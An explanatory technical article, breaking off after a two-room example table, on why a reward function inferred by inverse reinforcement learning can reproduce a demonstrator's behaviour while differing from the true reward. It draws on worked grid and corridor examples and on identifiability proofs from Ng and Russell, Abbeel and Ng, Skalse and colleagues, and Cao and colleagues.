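# Why an inferred reward function can solve the task and still differ from the true reward

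## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent can do or bring about. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a demonstrator's observed behaviour and infers the reward function from it. Researchers use IRL in robotics, route planning and the study of animal behaviour, and economists use a closely related method under another name.

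An inferred reward function often produces good behaviour without matching the true reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), a simulated agent moves on a grid that contains lava, water, a towel for drying off and a recharging station. The inferred reward had a flaw, apparently involving the water, but the agent trained on it still performed well because the best path has no water on it. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) measured a similar mismatch in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. They gave their method the demonstrator's best action in every square of a 16 × 16 grid. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean that the two are proportional, and a random reward would score around 0). An agent maximising the inferred reward would pick the demonstrator's action in 94% of the squares.

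### States, actions and returns

An agent can act well on wrong reward values, and this is easiest to see on a grid small enough to work out by hand, such as three squares by three. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is the top-right corner, and the bottom-right corner is a puddle. The squares are the states. In each state the agent has four actions (up, down, left, right), and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Here every move succeeds, whereas on the grid Zhu and colleagues used, each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The true reward, which the demonstrator follows, is +10 for entering the goal, where the episode ends, −5 for entering the puddle, and 0 for any other move.

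A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a route is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a four-move route that stays dry has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The route along the bottom edge also takes four moves, but its second move lands in the puddle, so its return is 7.29 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.79. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and on this grid it follows any shortest dry route. An agent that takes the bottom route has a regret of 4.5, the true return it loses compared with an optimal policy. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

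### The noisy demonstrator

A perfectly optimal demonstrator never wastes a move, and people do. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out what this does to a method that insists on optimality: a set of human demonstrations may not be perfectly optimal for any reward function except a trivial one, such as zero everywhere. Most methods therefore assume a demonstrator who usually picks good actions and picks bad ones more rarely the worse they are. The standard form is the Boltzmann policy:

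π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. Near β = 0 all actions are about equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one.

In the bottom-middle square of the small grid, Q\* is 8.1 for going up, 7.29 for bumping into the wall below (which wastes a turn), 6.56 for going left and 3.1 for stepping right into the puddle. With β = 1, the demonstrator goes up 60% of the time, bumps into the wall 27%, goes left 13% and steps into the puddle 0.4%. With β = 5, it goes up 98% of the time.

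A second justification for the formula comes from economics. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare IRL with the econometric study of choices made over time, where researchers suppose that people choose the best action but that the observer cannot see part of their reward. If the unseen part follows a particular bell-like distribution, the extreme value distribution, choice probabilities take the same exponential form. Strictly, the values inside the exponential then also allow for future noise. IRL researchers derive this version, called the maximum causal entropy policy, by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the distribution is restrictive and that much of its appeal is computational, since other natural choices give no closed formula, so the most common assumption about demonstrators is made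 partly for convenience.

How often a noisy demonstrator makes a mistake is also evidence of how bad that mistake is, provided the mistakes follow the formula. Suppose the penalty for stepping into the puddle were 1 instead of 5. A perfect demonstrator would behave exactly as before, but a noisy one with β = 1 would step into it from the bottom-middle square 18% of the time, up from 0.4%.

### The inverse problem

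Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behaviour. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell formalised it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The inputs are the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, along with the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories. The learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how actions follow from reward, such as the Boltzmann policy.

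Gleave and Toyer derive the most widely used procedure. In its simplest form the reward is a weighted sum of features, which on the small grid could be "enters the goal" and "enters the puddle". The steps are these:

1. Start with arbitrary weights and compute the noisy-optimal policy for them.
2. Work out how often, with discounting, that policy triggers each feature, and do the same count for the demonstrations.
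3. Move each weight by an amount proportional to the difference. If the computed policy enters the puddle more often than the demonstrator did, the puddle's weight goes down.
4. Repeat until the counts agree.

This loop never compares the learned weights with the true ones, which are unknown. Its only error signal is the difference in behaviour, which is zero once the behaviour matches. The resulting agent still does well if the true reward is built from the same features. Any policy's true return is then the true weights multiplied by its feature counts, so two policies with equal counts earn equal true return, whatever weights the learner ended up with. Abbeel and Ng had already built an algorithm on this fact in 2004, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that its performance comes close to the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even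 though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards both to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising and to build agents that learn skills from experts. For the second purpose, they argued that the reward, and not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A copy of the expert's turns is of little use at a junction the expert never passed, but a planner can find a route from anywhere using a reward that captures what the expert cares about, say time and tolls. Such a reward is hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer note that even inserting a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward when the robot sees only pixels.

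In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, Google Maps inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists need an inferred reward to remain accurate after the rules change, so a good fit to old behaviour is not enough. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car buyers' preferences under the old tax and then computed how people would behave under new ones.

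### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are not the only source of data. In preference learning, a person looks at two trajectories and says which is better, which spares the person from having to perform the task. The usual behavioural model here is the Bradley–Terry model. For trajectories ζ₁ and ζ₂ with returns G(ζ₁) and G(ζ₂),

P(ζ₂ preferred to ζ₁) = exp(β G(ζ₂)) / [exp(β G(ζ₁)) + exp(β G(ζ₂))]

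The same Boltzmann model applies to whole trajectories, where the probability of preferring one to another depends only on the difference in their returns. With β = 1, it predicts that a judge will prefer the dry route (return 7.29) to the wet one (2.79) 98.9% of the time. If the puddle's penalty were only 1, the figure would be 71%. The learner adjusts the reward until the predicted percentages fit the judgements.

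Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that a learner can infer only the order of the returns from the comparisons of a judge who never errs, but can also infer the sizes of the differences from unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise. They stress that the Boltzmann result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds. Comparisons have a clear advantage over demonstrations because the learner can ask about situations that no demonstrator would enter, though Gleave and Toyer note that they require more work from the person answering.

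### Three standards of success

Researchers who report that a method "recovers" a reward may mean different things. The weakest standard is that the agent succeeds at the task by reaching the goal. A stricter one is that the agent behaves as the demonstrator would. The strictest is that the inferred reward is the true reward, apart from differences that never matter, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number or potential shaping (a way of adding reward that never changes which policy is best). The small grid shows how these standards differ. Suppose two learners both get the goal right and differ only about the puddle.

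| Reward | Goal | Puddle | Reaches the goal? | Behaves as an optimal demonstrator? | After a barrier goes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +10 | −5 | Yes | Yes | Walks round |
| Inferred, puddle missed | +10 | 0 | Yes | Not reliably | Wades |
| Inferred, puddle too mild | +10 | −1 | Yes | Yes | Wades |

If the inferred reward for the puddle is 0, all six shortest routes tie, and one of them goes through the water. An agent that takes that route completes the task but does not match the demonstrator's behaviour, and it loses 4.5 of true return. If the inferred reward for the puddle is −1, the best actions are the same as the demonstrator's in every square, even though that reward is still wrong by a factor of five.

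The error shows up only when the setting changes. If a barrier separates the bottom-middle square from the centre and the agent starts at the bottom-middle, the dry route now takes five moves and returns 6.56. Wading takes three moves and returns 3.1 under the true reward but 7.1 under the milder one, so the agent with the milder reward wades.

Robot experiments also show that an inferred reward can work where copying the behaviour fails. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the demonstrations for a pick-and-place task were gestures that reached toward the goal without picking up or placing anything, so an agent that copied them exactly would have failed. The method had learned from labelled examples which rewards go with which behaviour. Agents trained on its inferred rewards scored 0.822 on a scale of closeness to the goal, against 0.903 for agents trained on the true reward, and every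 imitation method scored zero or below. Some researchers no longer use the demonstrator's behaviour as a target. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) contrasts IRL with models that score task completion directly from observations, which can rate an agent that completes the task differently from the demonstrator.

Published results still conflate whether an inferred reward is useful with whether it is the true reward. Under the heading of reward recovery, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports success rates in a simulated maze and counts of completed subtasks in a simulated kitchen. For two harder tasks, it measures whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. These are reasonable tests of whether a reward is useful, but they are weak evidence that it is the true one. *On the Performance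 of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) had already objected that on many test problems of the time, a method needed only to find the goal point to perform well.

The right standard for an inferred reward depends on its use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give each use its own measure of error. For imitation, it is the difference in true return between the copy and the original. For planning, possibly under new dynamics, it is regret. For learning the reward itself, it is the distance between two reward functions. The same inferred reward can have a small error for imitation and a large one for learning the reward itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same practical distinction. Whether the inferred preferences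 are the real ones matters for understanding a person's preferences, but not for producing a good imitator.

### Where the gap comes from

An inferred reward can differ from the true one for three reasons:

- Some reward functions are indistinguishable, because they lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and no amount of further data from it would separate them.
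- Coverage can be missing, because the demonstrations never enter some situations and so leave the rewards there almost unconstrained.
- The behavioural model can be wrong, in which case the learner misreads the actions it sees, and Skalse and Abate think that some error of this kind is unavoidable with real people.

The 16 × 16 grid of Zhu and colleagues isolates the effect of indistinguishable rewards. Their method was given the best action for every square, and the demonstrator was exactly as optimal as the method assumed. The method accepts only rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal, so the 6% of squares where the actions differ are presumably ties. The similarity was still only 0.85, because many reward functions meet this requirement and the method selects among them by other criteria, such as a preference for rewards that are zero in most squares.

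## Proofs that one behaviour fits many reward functions

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) showed exactly which reward functions fit a perfect demonstrator's complete policy. Later proofs did the same for other kinds of data and showed when ambiguity about the reward matters.

### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell attach reward to states, so R is a list with one number per state. They label the actions so that a1 always stands for the demonstrator's choice. As The Gradient presents their theorem, the demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

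(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_a is a table of transition probabilities, in which each row gives the chance of each next state if the agent takes action a in that row's state. The middle factor, (I − γP_a1)⁻¹, equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, with one term for each time step. Multiplying it by R gives V, the expected return from each state for an agent that always takes the demonstrator's action, a1. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state be at least as high under the demonstrator's action (P_a1V) as under any other action (P_aV).

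Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the proof in a few lines. An optimal action maximises the current state's reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The agent collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so the optimal choice depends only on the expected value of the next state under each action.

A corridor with three states shows how loose the condition is. From A, the action "right" leads to B, and from B it leads to the goal G, which the agent never leaves. "Left" leads to A from either state. The demonstrator always goes right, and γ = 0.9. If the agent collects r_A, r_B or r_G for every step it spends in the corresponding state, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

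- At A: r_A ≤ 0.1 r_B + 0.9 r_G
- At B: r_A + 0.9 r_B ≤ 1.9 r_G

A reward of 1 at G and 0 elsewhere satisfies both. So does a reward of 2 at B and 1 at G, even though the reward at B is twice that at the goal, and so does a reward of −5 at A, −50 at B and 1 at G. With r_A = 0 and r_G = 1, turning back at B becomes the better choice only once r_B exceeds about 2.1.

Each inequality divides the space of possible rewards along a flat surface and rules out one side. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards are bounded above and below, the remaining ones form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces that contains the average of any two rewards in it. Even knowing the whole policy exactly therefore only narrows the answer to a region, usually a large one.

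Zero reward always lies in that region. The left side of the condition is a matrix multiplied by R, so R = 0 turns it into 0 ≥ 0, whatever the dynamics or the demonstrator's behaviour. Any other constant reward also satisfies the condition, because each row of P_a1 and P_a adds up to 1 and the difference cancels. Under a constant reward, every behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that more experiments cannot remove the zero solution. An indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like an agent with real preferences, so a method that always recognised indifference would sometimes mistake an agent with preferences for an indifferent one.

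A zero reward is excluded if we also assume, as Skalse and colleagues do, that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action the demonstrator never takes must then be strictly worse than those it does take, and under a zero reward no action is worse than another. Skalse and colleagues concede that this assumption may be demanding.

### Choosing one candidate

Ng and Russell wanted a single answer, so they added two preferences. Their program maximises the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next best action, summed over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. The rewards also need an upper limit, since otherwise the program could widen the margin without limit by scaling up all the rewards.

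In the corridor, the two margins add up to 2.8 r_G − 2 r_A − 0.8 r_B. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the program's answer depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | r_A | r_B | r_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, and only the researcher's preference for simple rewards changes. A demonstrator whose true reward was 1 at B and 0.5 at G would also go right every time, so the program would return the same four answers, none of which would match that true reward.

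Ng and Russell called these preferences "natural heuristics" and did not present them as evidence about the true reward. The margin itself has more than one definition. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) sum the lead of the demonstrator's action over each of the others, while The Gradient describes its lead over the next best one. These versions can favour different rewards when there are more than two actions. A simple reward may be more likely in a particular case, but that is the researcher's prior belief about the demonstrator. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, researchers proposed many such selection rules, and the ambiguity held back the theory of IRL for a long time. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues recast the problem as computing the whole set of rewards that fit, which postpones choosing one.

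### Why potential shaping changes nothing

Some of the rewards that fit are equivalent to the true one in a much stronger sense. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied them because designers often add small rewards along the way to speed up learning, and a careless addition can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on that paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, the bicycle can earn more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. In earlier experiments by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist did this, riding around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

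The remedy is to give each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Moving back then costs what moving forward earned, apart from discounting. Over a route through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and Φ(s₂) and every later term cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term approaches 0 as n grows, because γ is less than 1, and it is exactly 0 if the route ends in a final state with zero potential. Every route from s₀ therefore has its old return minus the same number, Φ(s₀), so the best route is unchanged.

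This argument applies to each route separately and never uses the transition probabilities, so potential shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, shows that it also preserves each policy's shortfall from the optimum, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. The notes trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the agent collects it for ever, because this amounts to shaping with the same potential everywhere. If rewards stop at the goal, the constant can make avoiding the goal better than reaching it. Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 1 for reaching G and 0 for everything else, and a designer adds 1 to the reward for every move. Reaching the goal by the direct route then returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 =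 2.8, whereas staying at A for ever returns 10.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that is certain to preserve the optimal policy when nothing more is known about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes may preserve it too. For example, the milder puddle penalty on the three-by-three grid changed the gap between the wet and dry routes, which shaping cannot do, but left the best actions the same.

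### A reward that penalises success

The corridor also shows how different a shaped reward can look from the true reward. This time the reward depends on both the state and the action. The true reward is 1 for going right at B and 0 for everything else, including every step after reaching G. The potentials are Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0.

| Move | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
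|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A, to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Left at A, staying there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right at B, to G | 1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| Left at B, back to A | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

Under the true reward, the direct path to the goal returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the shaped reward, it returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. A detour to B, back to A and on to the goal returns 0.729 under both, because the shaping reward of 4.5 for going to B cancels the discounted −4.5 for coming back. An agent trained on either reward goes straight to the goal.

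The sign of the shaped reward for arriving doesn't show whether the demonstrator wants to arrive, since any Φ(B) above 1 makes it negative. Reading the shaped rewards as likes and dislikes would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the demonstrator likes B and dislikes arriving. The cosine similarity between the two columns of rewards is −0.51, far below the 0.85 that Zhu and colleagues measured, even though the behaviour here matches perfectly.

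A different choice of potential removes the reward for reaching the goal. If Φ is each state's optimal value (0.9 at A and 1 at B), going right gives a reward of 0 in both states, while going left gives −0.09 at A and −0.19 at B. The agent still walks to the goal, but only because every other move carries a penalty.

### The same reward after a change in the dynamics

If the two actions at A are swapped, "left" leads to B and "right" stays at A. B works as before, and every reward stays attached to the same state and action. Under the true reward, the agent adapts at once by going left at A and then right at B, and it earns 0.9.

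With the shaped reward, going right at A still gives a reward of 4.5, but the agent remains at A and can repeat the move. Doing so forever returns 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, while going to the goal returns −3.6. Even an agent that starts at B, one step from the goal, turns back, because going to A and staying there returns −5 + 0.9 × 45 = 35.5, while going to the goal returns −4. Under the true reward, staying at A returns zero. The true and shaped rewards now lead to opposite behaviour, although no demonstration in the old corridor could distinguish them.

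This is consistent with the proof that shaping is safe under any dynamics, because the learner stored the 4.5 as a reward for going right at A, not for moving from A to B. If it had stored the 4.5 as a reward for moving from A to B, the swap would do no harm, because the reward would follow that move to its new action. In the old corridor, going right at A and moving from A to B were the same event, so the learner could not tell from any amount of data there which of them earned the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that every form of potential shaping can be hidden in this way when moves never fail and reward depends only on state and action.

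They also proved a more general result about changed dynamics, for rewards that may depend on where an action leads. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each state has the same average as 101 for one and −99 for the other, so an agent that maximises expected return behaves identically under both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. If the probability of reaching the state with reward 101 rises to 60%, the constant reward still averages 1 but the other averages 21. In general, if the dynamics of a state and action change at all, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action that expected reward under the new dynamics.

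The proof compares two weighted averages of the rewards for the possible outcomes, one fixed by the old data and the other used by the new dynamics. Two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so some list of rewards can always give both averages their required values. This is a worst case. The theorem shows only that such a reward exists, and a real learning method might never choose it. But if a method does better than the worst case, that is because of its built-in preference for some rewards over others, since the data do not rule out the bad reward.

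### Performing well without the right weights

None of this matters to someone who only wants a good copy of the demonstrator in the original environment. Policies with equal feature totals earn equal true return, and Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee for totals that match only approximately. They take each feature to lie between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the true weights to add up to at most 1. If μ is a policy's list of expected discounted feature totals and w is the list of true weights, then

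|w·μ(copy) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(copy) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ 1 × ε

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers and ε is the largest allowed distance between the two lists of totals. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the limit on the weights. The inequality holds for every set of weights within that limit, so it holds for the true ones, whatever they are.

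On the three-by-three grid, suppose a copy takes the wet route once in a hundred attempts. Its total for the puddle feature is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, compared with 0 for the demonstrator, and their totals for the goal are equal. The true weights, scaled down to fit the limit, are 0.667 for the goal and −0.333 for the puddle, so the copy loses 0.003. The guarantee limits the loss to at most 0.009, and this bound would be the same if the puddle's weight were positive.

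Their algorithm gets the totals to match by repeatedly looking for a reward on which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far:

1. Find the weights that give the demonstrator the largest lead over all the earlier policies.
2. Stop if that lead is ε or less.
3. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 1.

At the end, no weights within the limit make the demonstrator beat every policy in the collection by more than ε. A mixture of the policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run, then comes within ε of the demonstrator's totals. The weights found along the way serve only to produce the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about any of them.

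Abbeel and Ng also gave a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. The number depends on how many features there are, not how many states, but it is a very conservative estimate. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 175,000 demonstrations. In their test on a 128 × 128 grid, a few demonstrations brought the algorithm close to the expert's performance.

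In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including some deliberately dangerous ones, and the algorithm reproduced all five. The reward weights it inferred mostly made sense. In one style, the driver kept to the verge on the right and returned to the road only to hit cars, spending 71% of the time on the verge and 29% in the right lane. The algorithm's copy spent 73% of the time on the verge and 27% in the right lane, but its weights were 0.056 for the verge and 0.059 for the right lane. A reader could not tell from those two weights alone where the driver spent most of the time, although other features, such as the distance to the nearest car, also affected the behaviour.

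The guarantee is only that the policy will do about as well as the demonstrator, so the demonstrator need not be optimal or follow a particular behavioural model. If the features omit part of the true reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest amount omitted. The guarantee also depends on the dynamics, because a policy whose totals match the demonstrator's in one environment may have quite different totals in another.

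### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues extended this analysis from perfect demonstrators to the other common data sources. They treat a data source as a function that maps a reward to whatever the learner would see with unlimited data. The learner can't distinguish two rewards that produce the same output. For every source except error-free comparisons, their theorems describe exactly which changes to the reward leave the output unchanged. For error-free comparisons, they have only a partial answer.

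| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| The policy of a Boltzmann demonstrator with known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the overall scale, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |
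| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories, with known β | The same, except that the scale is known |
| Boltzmann comparisons of trajectory fragments, with known β | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

Of the two demonstrators, the perfect one leaves far more open, because only a noisy demonstrator's mistakes show how much better one action is than another, as they did for the puddle. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

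log[π(right | B) / π(left | B)] = β[Q\*(B, right) − Q\*(B, left)]

In the original corridor, with the true reward and β = 1, the demonstrator at B goes right 54.7% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds of going right is 0.19, which equals the difference between the value of arriving, 1, and the value of turning back, 0.81.

The demonstrator's mistakes are informative only because they are rarer when they lose more reward. A demonstrator who picks a random action one time in ten, however serious the mistake, reveals no more about the reward than one who never makes mistakes. The learner must also know β, since a reward ten times as large with a β one tenth as large gives the same action probabilities.

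Potential shaping still doesn't change the percentages, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. In the shaped corridor, going right at B is worth −4 and going left is worth −4.19, so the difference is again 0.19. Skalse and colleagues proved that the maximum causal entropy policy leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as the Boltzmann policy.

Comparisons of short fragments can separate the two corridor rewards. If a judge compares the single step from B to G with an empty fragment in which nothing happens, the Boltzmann model gives

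R = (1/β) log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that the judge prefers the step. With β = 1, P is 73% under the true reward of 1 and 2% under the shaped reward of −4. Comparisons of complete routes from A cannot do this, because shaping changes the return of all of them equally. The theorem assumes that the judge rates a fragment only by the reward earned within it. Whether a person shown a single step towards a goal would really ignore where it leads is another matter.

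All the entries in the table concern complete policies or comparisons of all possible trajectories, but recorded demonstrations can contain less information. A perfect demonstrator visits only some states. In the others, the reward can take almost any value, provided that it never makes leaving the usual path attractive. This coverage problem persists even with infinitely many recordings. By contrast, a Boltzmann demonstrator eventually tries every action, so it reaches every reachable state.

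### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of this ambiguity does not matter if the inferred reward is used only to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, because every reward that fits the data then leads to the same optimal behaviour.

For Boltzmann demonstrators, their results support the stronger claim that any reward that fits ranks every policy in that environment just as the true reward does. This is because potential shaping changes the expected return of all policies by the same amount, and S′-redistribution does not change it at all. The ranking of suboptimal policies matters because training often stops short of the optimum. A reward inferred from a perfect demonstrator, however, may rank the second-best policy below the tenth-best.

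Error-free comparisons between outcomes reveal only the order of their rewards. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 2, and a risky one gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The safe action is better, because the risky one averages 1.5. A learner that knows only the order of the three rewards might infer values of 0, 2 and 10. It would then choose the risky action, which would average 5 under those values.

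The favourable conclusion also assumes unlimited data, and the more reliable the demonstrator, the longer a learner has to wait for informative mistakes. On the three-by-three grid with β = 5 and a puddle penalty of 5, the demonstrator steps from the bottom-middle square into the puddle about once in 70 billion visits. If the penalty were 1, it would do so about once in 150. A thousand visits without a step into the puddle are therefore good evidence against a penalty of 1, but they cannot distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 50.

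The learner's behavioural model must also be right, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely either perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The dynamics must stay the same too, as the swapped corridor showed. The proofs are therefore most reassuring about imitation in a familiar setting, where copying the demonstrator's policy would often have been enough, and least reassuring about transfer, one of the main reasons for inferring a reward.

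Combining several kinds of data can help if each rules out reward functions that the others don't. But Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so adding comparisons to demonstrations may help little. They see more promise in data from several environments. Amin and Singh proved that, with perfect demonstrators, such data can rule out reward functions that data from a single environment cannot. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved the same for noisy demonstrators.

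## Proofs that demonstrations in several environments narrow the choice

Demonstrations in a second environment help because rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment often predict different behaviour in another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proved that almost no ambiguity about the reward would remain if a learner could watch the demonstrator in every environment.

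In their set-up, a person has the same private reward in every task, and each task adds a reward that the learner knows. For example, a driver always cares about courtesy, and a parking task adds a reward for getting into the space. Both rewards depend only on the state. Two private rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if one equals the other plus the same number in every state.

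### What remains after every possible task

One half of the proof is immediate, because a constant that the agent collects for ever never changes which policies are best.

For the other half, suppose that two private rewards, θ and θ′, differ by more than a constant, and that the task reward is −θ′. A person whose private reward is θ′ gets a total reward of zero in every state and is indifferent between all policies. A person whose private reward is θ gets θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. If that person starts in i and can either stay there for ever or move to j for ever, only moving is optimal, so this one task distinguishes the two rewards.

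The added task reward also fixes the scale, which a perfect demonstrator's behaviour would otherwise leave open.

Amin and colleagues call the remaining ambiguity "merely representational and of no real consequence", because an agent that knows the reward up to a constant can act optimally in every task. This is true of their tasks, which never end, but not of tasks where rewards stop at a goal, as in the A–B–G corridor. The constant also determines which rewards are positive, so the data can show that a person prefers one state to another but not that the person likes either.

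A learner that can design the tasks can find the reward from few demonstrations. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at zero and let the person choose, in every other state, between staying forever and going to the reference state. The person stays if the state's private reward plus its task reward is above zero, so each demonstration shows, for all states at once, whether the private reward is above or below a number the learner picked. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

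The guarantee no longer holds when the learner cannot choose the tasks. If the same task repeats, an agent can copy the first demonstration and never make a mistake, while learning nothing more about the reward. Amin and colleagues still proved a limit on the number of tasks in which the agent does noticeably worse than the person. This limit grows roughly with the square of the number of reward parameters, and an agent can stay within it without identifying the reward.

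### Two discount factors or two environments

Cao and colleagues showed that two settings can be enough if the demonstrator is noisy. Their demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy policy with a known β, and the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. The argument has four steps:

1. In one environment, pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then explains the observed policy π and makes v(s) the demonstrator's expected return from s, including the bonus for randomness: r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]. Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that action a may lead to. The policy reveals nothing about v, so one number per state remains free.
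2. Observe a demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor or different dynamics. This gives a second formula of the same form, with its own policy and its own unknown values ṽ(s).
3. Set the two formulas equal. The reward drops out and leaves one linear equation for every state and action. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns.
4. Solve the equations. If the two settings differ in the right way, the only freedom left is a constant, and putting v back into the first formula gives the reward up to a constant.

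Each choice in a single environment reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what follows, which makes the two hard to separate. A new discount factor can separate them because it changes the weight of future rewards but not the immediate reward.

An example with two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, can be solved by hand. A green button keeps the agent in its room, and a red button moves it to the other. The true reward is 1 for pressing green in the kitchen and 0 for everything else, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Potential shaping with Φ = −2 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen produces a false reward that fits the demonstrations just as well.

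| Button | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| Green in the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Red in the kitchen | 0 | −1.8 |
| Green in the hall | 0 | 0.2 |
| Red in the hall | 0 | 2 |

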